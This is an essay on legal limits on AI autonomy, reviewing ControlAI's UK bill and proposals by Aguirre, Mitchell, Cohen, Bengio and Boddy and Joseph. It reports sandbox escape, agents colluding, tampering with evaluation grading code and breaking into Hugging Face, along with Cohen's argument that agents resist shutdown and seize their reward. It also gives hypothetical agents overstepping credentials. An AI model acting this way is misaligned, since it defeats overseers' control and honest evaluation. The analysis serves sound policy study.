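Some of the essay's evidence is outdated. It argues that general knowledge does not bring general competence by citing models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. It also repeats a judgement that language models had not yet done anything important, which no longer holds after the proof Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The essay anticipated that these gaps in ability might close and argued that developers could then shape a model's abilities deliberately. That may work for drug research, but it is harder to see how a model could be excellent at writing software and poor at attacking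 it. The essay itself lists software engineering for life-critical systems among the domains where useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate.

One reader objected that many others would soon be able to build powerful unaligned AI, whatever the leading companies did. This is a strong objection to bounded AI as a substitute for a ban, but a weaker one if a ban on more advanced AI is already in force and the question is which models to permit under it.

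### Where an environment ends

The rule on breakout depends on the environment having a boundary. Suppose someone asks a browsing assistant to find a cheap hotel. Its environment includes whatever websites turn up, so it can hardly break out by visiting one. But every page it loads is on an external system that it reaches with the user's authorisation, and the words "even with authorisation" were written for this situation. The regulator might allow the assistant to read pages but object when it logs in as the user, submits forms or pays. Safin and Balta's scale, which runs from reading to irreversible changes, would be more useful for that decision than the idea of an environment. The website's owner may also disagree with the user and forbid automated visitors, in which case the two have designated different environments for the same assistant.

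A coding agent with a company's credentials is a harder case. Suppose the company asks the agent to repair the login fault and gives it a key to the company's cloud account, which also opens another team's servers. The agent deletes one of those servers to make room for its tests. It broke no barrier, because the key worked, but it left its environment if the task, rather than the key, defines that environment. Suppose the agent also finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. No security measure prevented this, but nobody authorised it. The words "even with authorisation" are valuable here because a regulator could forbid the company to give an agent such a broad key.

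Environments can also sit inside one another. Miotti cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave o1 a hacking exercise that turned out to be broken. The model gained wider control of its virtual machine and completed the exercise anyway. In Miotti's view, o1 broke out of one boundary but not all of them, since it never left the server. Miotti admits that people will always dispute whether such a case counts as a breakout, and wants outside inspectors, rather than the companies, to decide.

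### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and entered Hugging Face's systems. An August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents built on other agents' work on July 19 to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

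The agents crossed several boundaries, and a regulator could treat any of them as the start of the breakout. If each agent's environment was its own isolated workspace, the breakout began when the agents exchanged messages, before they had affected anyone outside. The five agents on the research computers had left the evaluation but were still inside OpenAI, while Hugging Face's systems were external by any definition.

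Anthropic disclosed a different problem, in which a faulty setup had left outside access open and a model could reach external systems without defeating any barrier. In effect, the model had a permission nobody meant to give it. Such cases are weak evidence of a model's ability to escape, but they show that developers can be wrong about whether an environment is closed.

OpenAI's agents were in the company's own evaluation, with no customer involved, so a rule limited to what customers may do with a permitted model would not have applied to them. ControlAI's brief would have applied, because it covers development as well as deployment.

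### An ability, an act or a permission

ControlAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the breakout rule forbids an ability, an act or a permission. If it forbids an ability, it applies before anything goes wrong, which is what campaigners who fear extinction need. However, whether a model can escape depends on its environment as well as its capabilities. A model that can get out of a badly configured sandbox may be unable to escape a computer with no network connection, so a developer could comply by building a better sandbox. Miotti allows for this, saying that a developer that finds such an ability should remove or constrain it, and that if it can do neither, the model "shouldn't be around". A regulator would have to test each model together with its environment, and test again whenever either changed.

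If the rule forbids an act, the Hugging Face break-in clearly violates it, and there are logs and a victim to prove it. But the penalty would come after the damage. OpenAI did not order the attack, so to penalise the company, a law would have to hold developers liable for whatever their agents do or make it an offence to fail to contain them.

A rule about permissions would limit what people may connect a model to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a reason to prefer such a rule. It separates a system's intrinsic features (its capabilities and propensities) from its extrinsic ones. The extrinsic features include its deployment context (its intended use and specific environment) and its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world). The playbook concentrates on extrinsic features because researchers do not yet understand well enough how intrinsic ones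 contribute to a loss of control. An inspector can read a list of accounts and network settings without knowing how the model works, although the list may be wrong, as Anthropic's cases show.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without permission. A limit on permissions works only if the system cannot get around it or does not try. ControlAI is therefore right to want a rule on ability as well. A statute should state the two rules separately, because developers are responsible for what a model can do, while the companies that deploy it decide which accounts to give it.

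### What the UK bill bans, monitors and leaves in use

ControlAI faced these choices when it drafted a law with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law.

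ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains neither prohibition. No clause requires a safety case or confines an AI to a designated environment. The draft mostly classifies AI systems by what they can do. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which covers every language model. Under clause 3, such a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to disable, replace, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

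This definition does not depend on how a system compares with human intelligence, so a system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would be lawful if it posed no such threat. Clause 3 also does not require the system to act alone, so a model that a hostile state could use to paralyse the police might meet the definition. Sobel's argument for the bill, published by PoliticsHome, concerns the narrower case of a system that nobody controls and that is "a threat actor in its own right".

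The draft addresses autonomy in clause 5, which lists four "precursor skills" that indicate how close a system is to superintelligence. They are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", which means with human involvement that is nominal, is limited to providing resources, access or execution at the system's direction, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control. An administrator who pastes a chatbot's commands without reading them is only providing execution, so the draft covers a case that a rule on deployed agents would miss. However, the test concerns what the system is capable of, so a more careful administrator would not change the result.

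Clause 7 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, and clause 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate one intentionally. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would normally have to order the forfeited weights destroyed. Clause 14 makes it an offence to work intentionally on automating AI research, and clause 18 applies the same penalties.

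The draft has lighter rules for the inputs to superintelligence. Under clause 12, the government could require large suppliers of computing power to record who receives it, how much they receive and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. These records might reveal that a customer was running thousands of agents, but nothing in the clause would stop the customer from doing so. Clause 13 would require developers to take precautions against improving the precursor skills, such as filtering training data. It would also require the minister to explain to Parliament which threats the precautions address, how each one works and why they are adequate. This resembles a safety case, except that the government has to write it. (The draft needs some repair. Clause 20, which sets the fine for ignoring the precautions, refers to the wrong subsection of clause 13.)

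The draft neither exempts nor bans existing models as a class. Anyone could keep using one, as an assistant or as an agent, unless it met the definition in clause 3. Improving one would be legally riskier. Clause 7 treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, and these skills belong to an AI system, which could include the scaffold as well as the weights. A programmer who wrote a scaffold to make a lawful model much better at hacking might therefore commit an offence without changing the weights. The Sanders and Casar bill in the United States leaves the equivalent question open. Under the draft, if a general coding scaffold improved hacking as a side effect, the question would be whether the programmer was reckless. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the programmer ignored it or unreasonably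 went ahead despite it.

Clause 29 comes closest to a limit on agents. The minister could direct a system's developer or operator to restrict its use for up to six months if a precursor skill in the system reaches or approaches a level that poses a material risk to national security. The minister could renew the direction, and could issue it even if nobody had broken the law. This power could be used to make a company disconnect a model from its tools while leaving the model available in a chat window. The draft does not suggest that use, but it requires the minister to consider whether less restrictive measures would be adequate.

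### The kill switch amendment and the government's response

Sobel and ControlAI also proposed an amendment to another bill, on cyber security and resilience. It would give a minister last-resort powers to order the shutdown of data centres during an AI emergency. When *A Narrow Path* came out, one reader had asked why the regulator should not control the kill switch, since a company would hesitate to use one that cost it money. The amendment would give that decision to the government. Shutting down data centres is an imprecise way to limit autonomy, though, because a data centre that runs agents may well run chat assistants too.

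ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines a superintelligence as an AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape its human overseers and disrupt the stability of relations between countries. Unlike clause 3 of the bill, this definition requires autonomy, so it excludes a weapon that only works in human hands. It also includes escape, which the bill's definition does not mention. It is narrower still because a system must meet all three conditions, so one that could escape and damage British security without affecting international stability would not qualify. In ControlAI's regulator brief, the test is whether an AI surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, so a brilliant but harmless system could be covered by the brief but not by the bill or the amendment.

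More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter in September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. According to Stan, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private members' bills very rarely become law, so the bill's prospects are poor without government support.

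The government had been cautious all year. In January it told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligence, and whether it is achievable, were still being debated (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In February it said it would legislate where necessary, but carefully and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

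On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. The accompanying statement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. This principle is closer to ControlAI's position than the government's September reply was, but it leaves open what counts as control. A programmer who approves every command has some control over an agent, and so does an observer who can only switch it off. If an off-switch is enough, the principle would permit most of the agents that ControlAI wants to prohibit.

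## Proposals to ban full autonomy, long-term planning or high agency

Burnham's principle does not specify how much independence is too much. Between April 2024 and September 2025, several groups of researchers proposed more definite limits. Some would restrict a combination of traits, and others a single trait, such as the ability to plan over a long period. Coding agents were much weaker then than they are now, so this section applies each proposal to a current agent. Suppose a company builds an agent on a permitted frontier model, gives it a command line inside a sandbox, and tells it to fix a login bug.

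### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold matches experts at predicting protein structures but does nothing else. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, but Aguirre rates it weak in both autonomy and intelligence. People have all three traits, and an AI that also had them could replace people entirely.

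Aguirre's rules become stricter as a system has more of the traits:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case limiting the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
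| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that limit, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only RT-4 systems would be banned, and an international agreement could lift the ban. A company could lawfully release an RT-3 system if it could guarantee that the system was safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide such guarantees, but for now they work only for short programs and simple properties. In the meantime, developers and operators of these systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre expects most companies to respond by not building such systems.

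The cap on computing also limits autonomy, though only weakly. Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including training, and traces it back until a person made a significant change to the input. If training took *C* operations and the system runs at *r* operations per second, it can therefore run without such a change for

*t* = (10²⁷ − *C*) / *r* seconds.

For example, a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train and runs on about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (roughly 10¹⁹ operations per second) would reach the cap after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Tapping a key to approve a command would probably not restart the count, since it hardly changes the input. But a single coding agent uses far less hardware, so it would never come near the cap.

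This leaves Tool AI, which Keep The Future Human says can provide almost everything people want from AI. Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to use existing systems, that many of the best scientific systems are narrow, and that medical researchers with good tools could do much of what a data centre full of artificial geniuses would. Aguirre accepts that cures would come later, but thinks the delay is worth it because society can still build more powerful systems once it knows how to make them safe. The evidence since then is mixed. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities verified, looks like the work of an expert with a powerful tool, but most of OpenAI's October 2026 results came from a single prompt.

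The coding agent in the example would be in RT-3, since it completes long tasks unaided, can work on many subjects and often performs at an expert's level. The same model in a chat window would probably be in RT-3 too, because Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy covers any system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without significant oversight. A hundred-line scaffold is enough to make a 2026 model do this. Aguirre would exempt "passive" AI from strict liability, but only if it has very little ability to act even after modest modification, so a chat assistant built on a frontier model would be unlikely to qualify.

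Aguirre says in a footnote that improving any one of the three traits tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Aguirre suggests training "myopic" models with little ability to plan, or pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either approach might work for future models, but neither would help a regulator with existing models unless developers retrained them and withdrew the old weights.

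### Systems that write and run their own code

Aguirre would accept a highly autonomous system if it were narrow or weak. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to full autonomy itself. They argue that the more control a user gives up, the more risk the system poses to people. Their five levels of autonomy describe how much of a program's behaviour the model decides, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role.

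At the lowest level, the "simple processor", the model's output does not affect what the program does next. In the login example, the program might just display the model's explanation of an error. A "router" chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out, such as sending the error report to the login team or the payments team. At the third level, "tool call", the model picks a function and supplies its inputs, for example by choosing which test to run on which file. A "multi-step agent" also decides which developer-written function to run next and when to stop. At the top level, the "fully autonomous agent", the model writes and runs new code.

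To connect these levels with risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would change with autonomy. For example, a multi-step agent can build on its own mistakes, and actions that are safe on their own can do harm in combination. As a warning, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

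This argument relies on plausible mechanisms, and the paper does not compare rates of harm at different levels of autonomy. Its conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" also fits poorly with its analysis, which finds that agents become more helpful at each level because they need less guidance. Mitchell and colleagues would keep "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people retain some control. Some people want artificial general intelligence for problems such as climate change and hunger, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should not be fully autonomous.

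Whether the coding agent is allowed depends on which of the paper's two definitions a regulator adopts. The table of levels describes a fully autonomous agent as one whose model "creates & executes new code". Almost every coding agent does this. The agent repairing the login fault might write and run a short script to reproduce the failure, and a scaffold such as mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, so every action it takes is code. A chatbot that writes three lines of Python to add up a column of figures and runs them in a sandbox would also qualify. Approving each command would not lower the agent's level, because the level depends on who wrote the code.

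Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under this definition, the login agent is semi-autonomous as long as its sandbox holds. This is a more sensible basis for a ban, but it again depends on whether a system can break out of its environment. Mitchell and colleagues wrote the paper while working at Hugging Face, and 17 months later OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

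A critic could say that writing code is a poor measure of lost control. A multi-step agent with a ready-made payment function could empty a bank account without writing any code, while a code-writing agent with no network connection might be unable to affect anything outside its sandbox. Mitchell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that developers control the code an agent can use at the lower four levels, so they can, for example, prevent it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. This is a good reason to treat code-writing as a warning sign and require a strong sandbox, but not to ban every agent that writes code, since a sandbox can block communication whatever code the agent writes.

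### Agents that plan over the long term

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a ban on building a narrower class of systems, "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. The article appeared in *Science*, and its five authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

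The argument starts with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. Michael Cohen explained it in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, drawing on an earlier paper. The argument assumes an agent that can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can and that gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by interfering with the process that delivers the reward, and that experimenting with this process does not have extremely large drawbacks for the agent.

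Suppose people reward the agent by entering a number on a computer. The agent could earn a high number by doing what they want or by taking control of the computer. If it is capable enough to take control, it can give itself the maximum reward from then on, unless somebody stops it. It therefore has reason to prevent people from switching it off and to keep using resources to make interruption less likely, since the probability never reaches zero. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

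Simple arithmetic shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose the agent can earn one unit of reward at each step, and that before each step people switch it off with probability *p*. Over *H* steps, it can expect a total of

(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ᴴ.

If the chance *p* of being shut down at each step is one in a thousand, an agent that cares about only ten steps expects to lose about half a percent of the possible reward, so it has little to gain by resisting shutdown. An agent that cares about ten thousand steps expects to lose 90%, and could almost double its expected reward by halving *p*.

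Cohen and colleagues want a ban instead of safety tests because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until people release it. Developers could try to trick the agent into believing it had already been released. Cohen expects this to work for years, until an agent can see through the trick.

Systems that do not plan far ahead would remain legal. In one such design, Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI, an agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives during that session. The session ends when the person presses the button to open the door, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase its reward. Cohen concedes that this design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. Pure imitators of human behaviour would also be legal, because Cohen thinks that even a perfect imitator would pursue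 goals only about as competently as the people it imitates.

Language models are somewhere between imitators and reward-seekers. Developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to make their answers more useful. In 2024 Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid", technically a reinforcement learner but a weak one, whose strength came from imitation. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes tests. Cohen's argument therefore applies more to current coding models than to the chatbots of 2024.

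Cohen's argument still does not apply directly to these models. Training on coding tasks usually rewards a model for finishing the task, not for anything that happens months later. A model trained with rewards also may not have reward as its goal, since it could have learned another aim that led to the same behaviour. But the events of July 2026 are some evidence for Cohen's concern. OpenAI's agents seemed to be looking mainly for the scoring method, and a few of them changed evaluation settings. They did not take over anything on the scale Cohen fears, and an evaluation score is not the same as a training reward. But they did interfere with the process that graded them, which many people would have considered far-fetched in 2024.

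The login agent would probably be legal under the ban. Its plan covers only an afternoon, and the proposal in *Science* concerns building new systems, so it would not directly affect an existing permitted model. In the interview, however, Cohen said he would also forbid people to *run* algorithms that produce arbitrarily competent plans when there is enough computing power to make escape possible. A company might break that rule without changing the model's weights if it put the model in a scaffold to compare thousands of plans for increasing the company's profits over ten years.

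Deciding which systems are "sufficiently capable" is difficult. Cohen and colleagues would judge this by whether developers used enough resources in training to make dangerous capabilities possible. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, agrees that advanced long-term planners are dangerous but objects to this test because much of an agent's reasoning ability can come from computation after training, such as searching through many possible sequences of steps. A model could therefore be below the threshold when training ends and become dangerous later in a better scaffold. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take on its own.

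Cohen admits that computing power is a "crude" measure and expects a ban based on it to stop some harmless systems. Cohen thinks this is acceptable because nobody knows how to make a capable long-term planner safe, and would relax the rules as the science improved. This does not address Osogami's worry that the rule would miss dangerous systems. A ban on running such algorithms would address it, if regulators could count the computation used after training as well as during it.

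### A predictor in place of an agent

Bengio and Cohen, who co-wrote the *Science* article, later helped to design an alternative to agents called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. The paper is a research plan and does not propose a specific legal ban. Bengio and colleagues do argue that society should not build superintelligent agents before it knows how to control them, and they hope that a useful alternative would make international rules easier to agree on.

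The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. The system is meant to consider every plausible theory, weighted by how well the data support it, instead of choosing one and trusting it. In standard notation, the probability it gives to an answer is

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

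where the sum is over the theories. Suppose an engineer asks whether a certain change will repair the login fault. The data give an 80% chance that the fault is in the password code and a 20% chance that it is in the database. The change would work 95% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. The system would answer 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the engineer would decide what to do.

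Considering every theory exactly would take far too much computing power, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues want to train it towards an objective with one best solution, the correct probabilities, so that more computing power should make the system both more accurate and safer. They contrast this with current AI, citing experiments in which models became more likely to deceive as developers trained them with more computing power.

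Even a system that only makes predictions could influence the world. An election forecast, for example, might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answers had no effect. They would also keep the training objective independent of real-world interaction, so that training could not reward the system for changing what it was supposed to predict.

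They propose three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments, and researchers could use it to study how to build more intelligent AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. The coding agent could still edit the login code, but the guardrail might stop it from deleting another team's server. If developers replaced agents with Scientist AI, the engineer would have to make every change by hand.

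A permitted language model would not count as a Scientist AI, even in a chat window with no tools. Developers train language models partly to imitate people, and Bengio and colleagues think that an imitator can learn deception and other human failings. They add that it could surpass people by communicating faster and running as many copies at once. Their view seems to conflict with the exemption Cohen had offered to pure imitators five months earlier. The two positions are compatible if Cohen meant one imitation of one person, but a law that exempted imitators would have to address what thousands of them could do together.

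Bengio and colleagues explain how anyone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A person asks it what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program could take the person's place in this agent loop. The researchers reply that their design is meant to prevent an accidental loss of control, and that preventing misuse will require security measures, laws and guardrails based on Scientist AI itself. This answer is reasonable for a system on a developer's own servers, but weaker if the weights become public, since users could leave out the guardrail.

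The other main objection is that people would lose the benefits of agency. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that agency can give AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack. Bengio and colleagues answer that science, at least, does not need agents, because researchers can use a system that predicts the results of experiments to choose which ones to run. This answer is less convincing for software development, where much of an agent's value comes from running tests and trying again when they fail.

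Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero's listed researchers include Cohen, whose work is largely about making agents safe, which is one sign of its direction. LawZero's *Michael Cohen* describes a search for kinds of agent to which the argument about reward does not apply, "with some success". A legislator could rely on Scientist AI as a substitute for the agents a ban would remove only if the predictor were about as capable as a frontier language model and its probabilities remained reliable on questions unlike those in its training.

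### Turning agency down inside the model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency inside a model, adjusting it and setting legal limits on it. They want some of the safety of Scientist AI without giving up agents. They define agency by three features. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, regardless of what each task requires. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. *Goal persistence* is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

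The method relies on activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent the text it is processing. As each piece of text passes through the network, each layer adds to a list called the residual stream. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this list, so moving the numbers in that direction strengthens the concept in the model's output.

To build a control for goal persistence, engineers would prepare many multi-step scenarios in which an agent either keeps trying or gives up. They would record the model's activations and train two simple classifiers called linear probes on them. The reader probe would score how persistent the model currently is, and the control probe would give a direction in which to push the activations. Engineers would then test the push at different layers, on scenarios not used in training, and keep the layers where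 it changed behaviour most.

In use, somebody would set a slider to a target between −1 and 1. As the model ran, software would replace the activations *h* at the chosen layers with

*h* + *αv*,

and keep adjusting *α* until the reader probe's score matched the target. Boddy and Joseph would set the scale so that *α* = 1 shifted the reader's output by one standard deviation on a standard set of scenarios. They hope that a given setting would then mean the same thing for different models. They also expect the method to be harder to deceive than a check on the model's answers, because it works on the model's internal activations.

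Most of this is still a proposal. Boddy and Joseph borrow the technique from a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, who used linear probes to read and change how a chatbot represented its user's age, gender, education and social class. That experiment shows that probes can control some of what a model represents, but not that a model has a single direction for persistence or that changing it would work over a task lasting hours. Boddy and Joseph call their three features a starting point and say the approach needs testing across different kinds of agent.

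They suggest four uses for the measurements. Regulators could require tests before release to check that an agent stays within its limits even when somebody tries to push it past them. Regulators could also set different limits for different industries. An agent in critical infrastructure, for instance, might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it was reliable without acting on its own assumptions. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency. Finally, governments could set a ceiling on agency, above which nobody could develop or deploy an agent.

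The coding agent would remain legal if its settings were low enough, but it might become much less useful. With low independence, it would stop to ask which customers had reported the fault. With low persistence, it might give up after the first failed test. The developer could apply the settings on its own servers, and the programmer would use the same scaffold as before. But if the model's weights were open, the programmer could remove the software that adjusts the activations.

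The sliders might also interfere with one another. Suppose the reader probe for independence calculates its score with a list of weights, *w*. Pushing the activations by *αv* to reduce persistence then changes the independence score by *α*(*w* · *v*), so moving one slider changes the reading for the other unless *w* · *v*, the overlap between the two directions, is zero. The controller could try to correct this, but if either direction also overlapped with the model's competence, a lower setting would make the agent worse at its job as well as less independent.

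A more serious problem for a legal limit is that much of an agent's persistence comes from outside the model. If a model with a low setting stops, a scaffold can restart it and tell it that the test still fails. Each call would comply with the limit, even if the system kept running the model all night. Preferences can also be stored outside the model. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that store a user's preferences between sessions, and how a stored preference for fast checkout can gradually become permission to skip confirming a purchase. It also cites work that treats keeping preferences as a core requirement for personalised agents, so a strict limit on preference rigidity could remove something users want.

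Boddy and Joseph could reply that a stored preference or a message to try again has to enter the prompt before it can affect the model. It would then change the activations, where a probe might detect it. This is plausible for preferences but less so for persistence, because each call could look like a new, modest request. A regulator would need to measure the agency of the whole system over an entire task, as well as the model's activations during each call.

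### Where each proposal applies

The table separates limits on training, on the finished model, on the system around it and on its use. A dash means the proposal has no specific limit of that kind.

| Proposal | Training | Model | System | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Registration or approval; ban above a computing cap | Stricter tier if people can easily make it autonomous | Safety guarantees and a kill switch at RT-3 | Cap on computing speed; strict liability for operators |
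| Mitchell and colleagues | – | – | No agents that can run their own code beyond preset constraints | People keep the ability to override |
| Cohen and colleagues | Ban on building capable long-term planners; controls on resources | – | Could include a planning scaffold | Cohen would also ban running such planners |
| Bengio and colleagues | A different training objective, with no specific legal ban | Predicts without pursuing goals | Guardrail that blocks agents' harmful actions | Laws and security against misuse |
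| Boddy and Joseph | – | Ceiling on measured agency | – | Lower limits in sensitive industries; insurance priced by agency |

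## Whether autonomy can be limited without limiting capability

Most of these proposals assume that a government could make AI less autonomous and still leave people most of its benefits. If a ban on superintelligence is to let existing models stay in use as assistants, that assumption depends on five premises:

1. The same weights can run at different levels of autonomy, so the level is a design choice.
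2. A limit on the level can hold, even though a scaffold is cheap to write.
3. Keeping autonomy low removes a large share of the danger.
4. Developers can stop training models for autonomy without losing the models' other abilities.
5. Assistant use keeps enough value for the limit to survive commercial pressure.

If all five claims were true, people could keep today's models, give up only the agents and be much safer. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and it often depends on the task or on who holds the weights.

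### The same weights at different levels

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as "a deliberate design decision" that a developer can change without changing the model or its tools. The two login repairs are an example.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would record an agent's level of autonomy. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer that added a tool for editing a database would have to renew it. Whoever controls the software around the model therefore chooses the level of autonomy, and that choice holds only until someone changes the software.

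So the premise is true, but it doesn't follow that a less autonomous agent would do the same job equally well. An agent that had to stop after an hour, or wait for a person after each command, might finish less of its work. Experiments on run length give some idea of how much less.

### How much a longer run adds

Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, a measure explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR finds out or estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

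P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the agent succeeds half the time. If *s* is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. It measures the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

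McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how an agent's score changes when the agent can run for longer. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of problems in the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted every problem ten times. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold summarized it, as Codex does.

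The table shows the six models' average score at the limit evaluators usually set and at the experiment's much higher limit.

| Problems | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the experiment | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
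| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics varied a lot between models, and that set had only 12 problems. The software gains were small partly because evaluators already allow long runs. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance there by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In medicine, however, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a long run had almost no advantage over a short exchange.

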